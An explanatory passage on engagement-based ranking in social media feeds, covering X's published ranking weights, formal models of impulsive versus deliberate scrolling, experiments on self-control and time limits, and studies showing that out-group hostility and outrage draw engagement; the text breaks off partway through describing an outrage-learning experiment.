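# Engagement-optimised recommender systems and the values they serve

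## How does a feed decide what to show?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. These systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023), and similar ones suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Most social media platforms rank by engagement, meaning the moment-to-moment actions a platform can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The system estimates how likely a user is to engage with each available item and puts the most likely first. Researchers usually compare this ranking with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. They use the term "amplification" for the extra exposure a post gets under ranking compared with the chronological feed.

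Critics say that engagement-based ranking favours displays of group belonging and quick reactions over thought, accuracy and what people would want on reflection. Defenders usually reply that people click on what they want. Both arguments depend on claims about what the ranking measures, so this section starts with how the ranking works.

### From following accounts to algorithmic discovery

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguished three ways a post can spread. In the subscription model, a post reaches the people who follow its author. Facebook and Twitter began this way, with no button for resharing. Adding that button created the network model, in which readers can pass a post on to their own followers, who can pass it on in turn. In the algorithmic model, the system ignores follower lists and shows a post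 to whichever users it predicts will engage with it.

Real platforms mix the three. Twitter relied almost purely on the network model until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. TikTok's "For You" page is close to purely algorithmic. YouTube combines subscriptions with the algorithm but relies much more on the algorithm, and Facebook and Instagram were moving towards algorithmic feeds when Narayanan wrote. Ranking matters even when a feed holds only posts from followed accounts, because few people scroll to the bottom. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

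Since the shift, a large following guarantees creators less than it did, because each post competes for an audience more or less on its own. Narayanan cites 2022 figures showing that an account's most-viewed TikTok video gets, on average, 64 times the views of its median video; on YouTube the ratio is 40. Such uneven rewards give creators a strong reason to find out what ranks well and make more of it.

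### The steps between opening the app and seeing a post

X is the easiest platform to describe in detail because it has put much of its ranking code online. The accompanying documentation (X, 2026) describes the sequence of steps for its "For You" feed.

When a user opens the app, the system loads a record of what that user recently liked, replied to and shared, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from the whole platform. To search the whole platform, the system uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and a second to do the same for every post, then keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

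The first filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts. For each remaining candidate, a prediction model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. A scorer combines those estimates into one number, and a further step lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The highest-scoring posts are checked for spam, violence and deleted material, then shown with advertisements among them. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 version, the system starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring, and shows the user 35. The extra 15 are there to replace any posts the last check removes.

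### Why platforms settle for engagement

A company may care about advertising revenue, users who come back next month, and perhaps even the health of public debate, but these goals don't help a program choose between two posts for one person in a fraction of a second. If somebody deletes the app in March, nobody can trace the decision to a post they saw in January. Engagement can be measured at once, because every post the system shows produces feedback, even if the user only scrolls past. Narayanan calls engagement a proxy for the higher goals, and adds that developers know its limits and combine it with other considerations.

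Engagement captures only revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked, and reflective preferences are what they endorse after thinking about it. Survey answers capture reflective preferences only in part. Psychologists have a standard list of 19 basic human values, called the Schwartz values, which includes caring, achievement and independent thought and is widely used in cross-cultural research.

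Platforms also differ over which actions count. In 2023, by Narayanan's account, YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time. A video scored zero if the user ignored it and one minute if they abandoned it after a minute. Until 2012 YouTube had ranked videos by the chance of a click, but it switched after misleading and sexualised thumbnails took over the site. TikTok combined likes, comments and play time, and its documentation described watching a video to the end as a strong signal. Narayanan suspects this is why clips under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after the company lifted its length limit, since short videos are easier to finish. Facebook used a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. Netflix started with the star rating it expected a viewer to give a film, which is a stated preference, and later moved to a more complicated method.

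### The formula, and a worked example

To turn several predictions into one ranking, a platform multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The probabilities come from models trained on users' past behaviour. The company sets the weights. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, which Narayanan, in a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, considered the most important part of the release. Twitter kept the weights in a file separate from the code because they need frequent adjustment, and it changed that file soon after publishing it. In the first version a reply had the same weight as 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm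 Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the revised weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like.

Suppose the system must rank two posts for the same user. One carefully explains a new tax rule, and the other is a provocative post about the rule's supporters. The example below uses invented probabilities and Twitter's revised weights.

| | Careful explainer | Provocation |
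|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Like term (× 0.5) | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Reply term (× 13.5) | 0.135 | 0.675 |
| Score | 0.185 | 0.695 |

The provocative post scores nearly four times as high, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. The score counts furious and grateful replies equally.

The example leaves out the other terms in Twitter's formula, including a large negative weight on the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested in this tweet". A provocative tweet that annoyed enough people could lose its lead because of this term.

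Each weight combines a judgement about an action's value with a correction for its rarity, and outsiders who lack the underlying frequencies cannot separate the two. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and replies are much rarer than likes, so a reply needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Twitter's ratio of 27 to 1 between replies and likes therefore does not mean that it thought a reply 27 times as valuable. For the explainer in the table, the reply term is only 2.7 times the like term. According to a comment JOPR found in X's 2026 code, the weights allow for how common each action is.

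A post's score also does not translate directly into audience size. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that their reach rose by the same factor, since reach also depends on how users respond and how the system reacts to those responses. In a simulation from his earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, cutting each user's chance of seeing a post by 10% barely changed how far it spread through the network, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold.

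### X's code in 2026

The 2023 system relied on many features engineers had designed by hand. X has since replaced them with a single transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from xAI's Grok-1 language model. It uses the user's engagement history to estimate the chances of many actions together. The documentation X released in May 2026 lists fifteen. Eleven are actions a platform might welcome, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author or pausing on the post. The other four are pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The formula is still a weighted sum of these estimates, with negative weights for the unwelcome actions.

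X disclosed the weights late. It published the first version of this code in January 2026, after Elon Musk, its owner, had promised monthly updates, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. The May documentation said which actions count for a post and which against, without giving a single number. The numbers came in August, in a release that made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today, drawing on an analysis by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider, gave these values:

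| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| "Not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

With these weights, the explainer in the earlier example scores 0.10 and the provocation 0.27, a smaller gap than before. If the provocation also has a 0.5% chance of drawing a "not interested", its score falls by 0.215 to 0.055, below the explainer's. The formula can therefore push down posts that irritate people. Whether it does depends on how well the model predicts irritation and on whether irritated people press the button, since many will just reply. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reproduced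 an August 2026 post in which Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing "ragebait".

X's remedy was to favour replies between people who know each other. If the user and the poster follow each other, the reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20, by JOPR's reading. After the sum, the system multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also cuts an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% of its score, and later ones further, down to a floor of 25%. It can lift one post from a little-known account to around fifteenth place, to give new authors some chance of being seen.

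In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the formula's apparent lack of a term for how long a user pauses on a post, because people pause on trashy material that they would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula includes a small one, 0.004 for each predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. The term's weight may grow. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately.

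The weights have also kept changing. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, put a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72 in early December. The exact figures need some caution because they come from one user's AI-assisted reading of the code, but Narayanan described frequent changes as normal practice in 2023. Any published table of weights, including the one above, goes out of date quickly.

The larger gap in the release is the trained model. In May X supplied a miniature version with two layers, and the August release did not add the parameters of the model that ranks the live feed. Readers of the code can therefore see that a post loses 234 points per unit of predicted probability that a person will report it, but they cannot see which posts the model predicts a given person will report. Those predictions matter more than the point values. As Narayanan pointed out about the 2023 release,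 two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data, because the patterns are in the data. Protecting users' privacy is a real reason for companies to withhold the data and the models.

Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, considers X's new code less transparent than it first appears in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. The code of earlier versions showed a preference for Musk's posts, but a transformer now selects what to show. If it had learned a similar preference, nobody could find it by reading the code.

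### What position does on its own

These calculations produce an order, and that order affects behaviour whatever the posts contain. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *The Ranking Effect*. They took screenshots of Reddit's r/popular, a feed of trending posts, and rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, so that different people saw the same post at different heights. Each of 585 American Reddit users looked at three such feeds and picked one to three posts from each that they would like to read more about.

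Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of selection by about 40%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of people would pick a post at the top, about 13% would pick it in the lower position. Only 27 participants named position as a reason for their choices, while 550 named the content of the post. Position also made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people judged a post to be.

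The participants were paid and chose from still images of ten posts, so the 40% may not carry over to people scrolling through a live feed. The direction of the effect is still a problem for engagement data. A platform trains its models on records of what users did, which was partly a response to the order an earlier model had chosen. Unless engineers correct for position, a post that the system once placed high will look like a post that people wanted more in the next round of training data.

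## Why do clicks differ from what people value on reflection?

Even if a platform corrected its data perfectly for position, so that every click reflected the post itself, it would still be assuming that people's choices show what they really want. That assumption often holds, but it fails for a party guest who keeps eating crisps while hoping that someone will move the bowl, and a host who judges by how much the guest eats will refill it.

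Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a mathematical model of scrolling. Their imaginary platform is run solely to make its users happy, without regard to advertising revenue. Any problem in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, and changing the business model would not fix it.

### Two decision processes in one user

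In the model, each user has an impulsive decision process and a deliberate one. The user sees items one at a time. If an item appeals to the user's impulses, the user goes straight to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the user deliberates about whether to leave. The user also deliberates about whether to open the app at all, taking into account the risk of getting stuck there.

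Four quantities determine what happens:

- Value (v) is the average benefit of an item, as the deliberate process judges it, while the user is still interested.
- Span (q) is the chance, after each item, that the user still has an interest in seeing more.
- Moreishness (p) is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another.
- The outside option (W) is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.

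A session begins with the items the user wants, which number 1/(1−q) on average and bring a net benefit of v − W each. Once the user has had enough, the session continues until an item fails to trigger the impulse. This overrun lasts p/(1−p) items on average. Each of them costs the user W, because the time now brings no benefit and could have gone elsewhere. Adding the two parts gives:

session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

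welfare = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If welfare would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Moreishness and span both make the session longer, but moreishness makes the user worse off, while span makes the user better off if v is greater than W.

The table applies the formulas to three feeds with invented numbers, setting W at 1.

| | Cooking lessons | Longer cooking course | Prank clips |
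|---|---|---|---|
| Value (v) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Span (q) | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Items the user wants | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Items in the overrun | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Session length | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Welfare | 14 | 23 | 1 |

A platform choosing between the cooking lessons and the prank clips by session length would pick the clips, because their sessions last 9 items rather than 6, although the lessons leave the user far better off. The longer course produces sessions exactly as long as the clips do, with 23 times the welfare, so more data on session length would not help the platform tell that course from the clips.

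Now suppose engineers make the clips slightly harder to leave. When moreishness reaches 5/6, the average session lasts 10 items and welfare falls to zero. Use climbs steadily up to that point, but with any further increase in moreishness the user stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. They connect this with heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

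### When longer use is good for the user

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the misalignment between engagement and welfare "is not universal" and depends on what content the platform has to choose from. They prove that if the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, the most engaging content must either be more moreish or combine a longer span with a lower value. For example, a series of long instructional videos has a longer span and a lower value than one short video that would have answered the question, so a user who deliberately watches the whole series still loses time.

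They also give conditions under which maximising engagement does little harm: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly the same value. The most welfare the user can then lose is

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where α is the highest moreishness of any content, β is the furthest that value strays from a typical level v₀, and T is the length of the session that would be best for the user. If α is 0.05, β is 0.1, v₀ is 3 and T is 6, the loss is at most about 1.4, out of a welfare of roughly 12.

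Some moreishness can be good for people, since a gripping story is both hard to put down and worth reading. Suppose raising p by 0.1 also raises an item's value by 0.08. With a span of 0.8 and W still at 1, sessions get longer as p rises, but the user's welfare increases only until p reaches 0.5 and then falls.

A platform could test which kind of content it has. If a change lengthens sessions but fewer people open the app, the content's moreishness (how hard it is to stop consuming) has probably increased. Break reminders are another test, because people who are still interested will scroll past them, while people who were only finding it hard to stop will leave. Platforms can also ask users directly, though surveys yield far less data than clicks.

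The model leaves open how moreish real feeds are. For simplicity, it assumes that content stays the same throughout a session and that users form no habits. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the deliberate process's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This is the model's most debatable assumption, and it is a moral one that no experiment could establish.

### Losing value without losing control

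Engagement can mislead a platform even if nobody is impulsive. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, describe users who always choose the best option available. At each step the platform offers two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items please everyone moderately. Niche items delight a few people and mildly displease the rest, so a niche item's average value across users is zero. If 1% of users are enthusiasts, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them, while a popular item is worth 1.

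When enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by showing only popular items, so it never finds out who the enthusiasts are. This happens because engagement counts each choice once, however much the user loves the item. A user shown two popular items already chooses something 84% of the time, so finding an enthusiast can raise that person's engagement by at most 16 percentage points, even though it may greatly increase their enjoyment.

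Besbes and colleagues propose starting each user on a mix of one popular and one niche item. After every choice, the system updates its estimate of the chance that the user is an enthusiast. If the estimate falls below its starting level, the system shows only popular items from then on. The trial is usually short, because about nine in ten ordinary users pass over the niche item the first time they see it. The table compares the results with those from showing only popular items, and they depend on how much the platform values later interactions.

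| Weight on each interaction relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

The system achieves this without measuring users' utility, using only data on their choices. However, the size of the gain results largely from the model's assumption that the rarer enthusiasts are, the more each of them loves niche items, so finding them remains valuable however few they are. Milder enthusiasm would bring a smaller gain. In simulations without this assumption, a similar policy still raised utility substantially with little loss of engagement, but only when strong enthusiasm was concentrated in few enough users.

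The two models imply different remedies. Variety helps a platform discover tastes it has never tested, but it does much less for a user who already knows the clips are a waste of time and keeps watching them.

### Paying for a lock

Both models describe what could happen. The best evidence that people use these apps more than they would choose to comes from an experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In spring 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day. The analysis covers the 1,933 who completed the study.

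To test for habit, the economists offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. If using an app had no effect on the later desire to use it, the gap should have closed as soon as the payments stopped.

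To test for self-control problems, a random 60% of participants were given a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people were deciding in advance, and most could not override a limit immediately. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 89% set one below their usual use at some point, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, though roughly half of that time moved to other apps on the phone. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they were content with their own use.

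From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because giving in also strengthens the habit and so increases later use. The estimate depends on assumptions about how fast habits fade and how demand responds to price. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys walked them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. But reweighting the sample to resemble the American population made the estimate larger.

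People also vary widely around the average. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the baseline survey, 42% said they used their phones the right amount.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence against engagement-based ranking is that it never varied the ranking. It shows that many people spend more time on these apps than they would choose in advance, but a chronological feed might produce some of the same overuse. Web browsers, which have no single feed, were also among the apps that participants most wanted to restrict.

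### What young adults click and what they ask for

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied choices between posts instead of total time. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and asked them to react as they normally would. Participants then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

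In a follow-up interview, 20 participants built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional young people: a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a conservative. The researchers compared these feeds with the same posts ranked by the engagement they had originally received on Facebook. The participants' rankings resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orderings did, and participants put more credible sources near the top. Most found their own feeds more satisfying. Eleven mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a guiding value, and five mentioned entertainment.

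The study gives a good picture of how people explain the gap. For example, one participant had liked a single conspiracy post and then received many more. But the study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who did not have one. The interview task may also have favoured worthy choices, since participants were deciding what fictional readers should read. Kim and colleagues designed it this way to reduce the pressure on participants to look good, but they accept that it made the task less like how people think about their own feeds.

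Four of the twenty built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company would want to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable. Asking those two for their values would not have been enough to give them the feed they described.

### The case for trusting behaviour

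A defender of revealed preference can object that people give up nothing when they allocate coins in a survey, whereas a click takes some of their time. People like to think of themselves as readers of serious news, and will say they are whether or not they read it. On this view, the gap in the young-adult study is between how people like to see themselves and what they actually choose, and a platform that relied on the survey answers would fill its feed with articles that nobody opens.

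The objection is strong against surveys but much weaker against the time-limit experiment, because setting a limit and giving up money to keep it are also behaviour. The same person reveals one preference when setting a 30-minute limit on Sunday for the next day, and another when reaching that limit on Monday night. Revealed preference alone cannot settle which choice a platform should follow. Platforms learn mostly from choices like Monday's, because these produce millions of data points. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly argues that high-volume behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

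Another objection is that people are bad at predicting what they will enjoy. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews the evidence. In a 2009 study by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people predicted their reaction to an event better from a stranger's report of their own reaction than from information about the event itself. Recommender systems similarly predict one person's reaction from the reactions of similar people.

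Chen and colleagues then tested the idea on MovieLens, a film-rating site that had asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for stronger recommender systems that the researchers trained. Adding members' forecasts to the information available to the systems cut the prediction error by 26%.

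This result weakens the claim that asking people is pointless, but only for a fairly easy case. Only 551 of the 26,020 forecasts could be checked against a later rating, mostly because people rate films they have chosen to watch. The trained systems were about as good as members at ranking a member's own films. The outcome was also a stated opinion, so the study cannot show whether ratings are a more accurate guide than viewing to what people value. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, which helps explain why platforms prefer signals they can collect without asking users.

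The objection from paternalism challenges the moral assumption in the two-process model. Somebody who watches silly videos after a long shift may be resting, and it is not obvious that a researcher, a regulator or even that person's more earnest self should overrule the choice. People can also overuse a product and still benefit from it overall. Allcott and colleagues put the welfare loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms each provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If those figures are even roughly right, users would lose more from having the apps taken away than they lose from overuse.

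This objection mostly doesn't apply to optional limits, since users set them for themselves and contented users can ignore them. Ranking by engagement is also a decision about what people will see, so a platform that keeps it is not simply leaving users alone. The surplus figures have a weakness too, since some people stay on a platform mainly because everyone they know is there. The brief cites research by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues in which users' reported welfare turned from positive to negative once the calculation included the harm to people who stay off the platform.

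Defenders can still reply that users who dislike their feeds should train them by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-process model to this case. Suppose a tempting video holds a user for ten minutes and a rewarding one for five. For an engagement-maximising system to gain more from rewarding videos, the user must open fewer than half of the tempting ones and give up any enjoyment the rest would have brought. This is worthwhile only for users who care enough about their future feed. Other users end up with a feed that serves the system's objective. Shirali finds that even a small button for signalling disinterest greatly reduces the foresight users need.

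Critics need to identify a particular feature or ranking rule and show that users would choose in advance to be without it, because regret about time spent online isn't enough to make their case. Allcott and colleagues use this test to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Critics also need evidence that people still like what they asked for once they get it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Participants preferred feeds based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time.

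Defenders of engagement optimisation need to show that a given platform's content meets the conditions under which engagement tracks welfare. High usage figures are not enough, because a cooking course and prank clips can produce the same figures. Better evidence would be, for example, that people whose sessions grow longer keep coming back and turn down free, easy-to-use limits on their use. A fair test of the large weight X puts on replies would be to let users decide on Sunday whether they want more posts like the ones they argued under last week, and then make the feed follow their answer.

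## Why do appeals to group belonging win engagement?

People often argue under political posts because they care about a group, and there is nothing wrong with that. In *The Need to Belong* (1995), the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that everyone needs at least a few lasting relationships. This requires frequent, mostly pleasant contact with the same people, and confidence that they care about one's welfare and will keep doing so.

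In a Facebook group, a patient with a rare disease may find the only other people who have it and talk to them for years. Large groups also draw together online after a shock. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (Marks, Kyrychenko et al., 2025) cites research which found that, after a terrorist attack in France, social media posts contained more positive social emotion than negative feeling.

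### What a ranking system can count

Platforms can record replies, shares and "love" reactions, but they cannot record whether one user would visit another in hospital. Posts about groups attract all three responses. Some of these posts display an identity, for example with a flag or a party slogan. Others praise the in-group, the group a person identifies with, or attack an out-group, a group that person sees as other or opposed. Someone who has never spoken to the user can make any of these posts for an audience of millions.

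Personal ties and shared labels can affect people differently. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* tested what makes people reply to someone who corrects them. In one online experiment, people were about 8 percentage points more likely to reply if they had a prior social connection with the corrector. They were about 3 points more likely to reply if they belonged to the same party, but that difference could have been due to chance. A field experiment and a second online experiment with 948 people showed the same pattern. A formula that scores all replies alike ignores this difference. X tries to capture it by giving extra weight to replies between mutual followers, and Facebook made a larger attempt in 2018.

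Sharing is also public, so people consider who is watching. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) linked a survey of 1,308 American Twitter users to the news links they had shared. Users who believed their followers were one standard deviation more like-minded shared 47% more links to reliable outlets on their own side and 26% fewer to those on the other side. Two experiments with 3,372 participants confirmed that a like-minded audience makes partisan sharing more likely, so the pattern is unlikely to come only from people attracting followers who like what they already post. Participants' reasons for sharing included wanting followers to like them, believing the story and agreeing with it.

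Fear of losing one's place in a group may add to the appeal of condemning others. *Social threat indirectly increases moral condemnation via thwarting fundamental social needs* reports two experiments in which exclusion left people's basic social needs unmet, and these unmet needs were associated with harsher judgements of wrongdoers. In a third study, social anxiety also correlated with harsher judgement (0.43), but loneliness did not. Worry about rejection may therefore matter more than a lack of company. However, the studies measured only people's judgements, and people who judge someone harshly don't necessarily post about it.

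### Attacking rivals and praising friends

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) provides the best-known evidence on which group signals spread. The researchers collected 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. In each post, they counted several kinds of emotional words and words that named either political side, such as "leftist" or a politician's name. They estimated how shares changed with each additional such word, allowing for follower count, links and pictures.

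| Each additional word | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| Naming the opposing side | +67% |
| Naming the account's own side | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| Expressing negative emotion | +14% |
| Combining moral judgement and emotion | +10% |
| Expressing positive emotion | −5% |

The effects multiply, so the model predicts about 2.8 times as many shares for a post with two words referring to the other side as for a similar post with none. The increase per word was 99% for politicians and 41% for news outlets. An earlier Twitter study, summarised in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, estimated that each moral-emotional word increased sharing by about 20%. The usual explanation is that moral language signals a group's identity and norms, while emotion gives people a reason to share it.

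The 67% figure covers all mentions of opponents, whatever the tone. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets announced that President Trump had been impeached, news big enough to spread without any hostility. Two other results suggest that hostility played a large part. Generic labels such as "right-wing" had an even stronger association with sharing than the full word list, so famous names do not explain the effect. Each out-group word was also associated with 119% more "angry" reactions, while each in-group word was associated with 57% more "love" reactions.

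In *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues (2024) distinguished mentions of the opposing group from hostility towards it. They studied 1.6 million posts by news sources in Ukraine from the months before and after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Before the invasion, the pattern resembled the American one. On pro-Ukrainian pages, each Russian name or place in a post was associated with 16% more engagement on Facebook and 23% more on Twitter, larger increases than for Ukrainian names or emotional words. After the invasion, those figures fell to 7% and 6%.

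The researchers also trained a language model to detect posts that praised Ukraine or Ukrainians and posts that disparaged Russia or Russians. After the invasion, solidarity was associated with 92% more engagement on Facebook and 68% more on Twitter, while hostility was associated with 1% more on Facebook and no detectable difference on Twitter. Solidarity was also associated with more engagement than hostility before the invasion, so a post that gains engagement by naming an enemy may not gain any by insulting that enemy. The gap was much smaller among ordinary Twitter users in Ukraine, whose posts got 14% more engagement with solidarity and 7% more with hostility.

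These figures need some caution because Kyrychenko and colleagues chose the two categories after looking through posts that had already done well, which made a strong result more likely. Platforms may also have been demoting hostile material. Marks and colleagues ran a better test in the United States, a preregistered study, meaning that they fixed their plan in advance. They classified 62,118 Facebook posts by 484 partisan accounts from July 2024, when a gunman shot Donald Trump and, eight days later, Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign. The table shows the extra engagement for each type of post.

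| | Before the shooting | After the shooting | After Biden's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican accounts, solidarity | +36% | +53% | +26% |
| Republican accounts, hostility | +43% | +20% | +51% |
| Democratic accounts, solidarity | +20% | +3% (not significant) | +91% |
| Democratic accounts, hostility | +46% | +55% | +79% |

Hostility drew more engagement than solidarity for both parties in the ordinary week, and solidarity drew more for each party after its own crisis. The reversal is clear for Republicans but less so for Democrats, because Democratic hostility also drew more engagement than before and the margins of error for the last two figures in the column overlap. Each period lasted only eight or nine days, so the study cannot show how long solidarity keeps its lead once a crisis has passed.

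Appeals to solidarity do not win engagement everywhere. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that videos stressing group division were more likely to draw engagement than videos appealing to belonging. References to a shared identity were associated with 4.7% fewer views.

All these comparisons are correlational, and an outlet may save its harshest language for its biggest stories. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* avoids that problem by using 43,932 headlines that the website Upworthy tested in randomised trials. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, identity language by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%. Negativity about out-groups raised it by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about in-groups. Clicking on a headline is private, so the wish to impress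 followers cannot fully explain why people engage with such material. These effects are also far smaller than 67%, though clicks per headline and shares per word are not directly comparable.

The evidence that negativity in general increases engagement is weaker. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* found no average effect of negative language across more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms, though results differed widely between platforms. In the accompanying experiments, readers looking for credible information took negative wording as a sign of manipulation, while readers looking for enjoyment sometimes found it more appealing. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative posts by news organisations in six countries received less engagement, but it covered only one platform. Engagement appears to depend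 more on who a post is negative about than on whether it is negative.

### How likes teach outrage

If attacks on opponents earn likes and shares, people may learn to make more of them. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested this on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then compared the feedback each user received for outrage on one day with how much outrage that user expressed the next day they tweeted.

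Users whose outraged tweets got twice their usual feedback, such as ten likes and shares instead of five, tended to express 2–3% more outrage the next day. The estimate accounts for how often they tweeted, their recent outrage and the feedback on their other tweets. Brady and colleagues argue that such small changes can add up. But the effect was weaker for users with longer histories on Twitter, so the long-term change can't be estimated by simply compounding 2% a day. These users may have already learned what their followers reward.

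Two experiments, with 120 participants each, tested cause and effect. Participants first scrolled through twelve tweets from a supposed new network. Half the participants saw nine tweets expressing outrage among the twelve, while the other half saw only neutral tweets. Participants then made 30 choices between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

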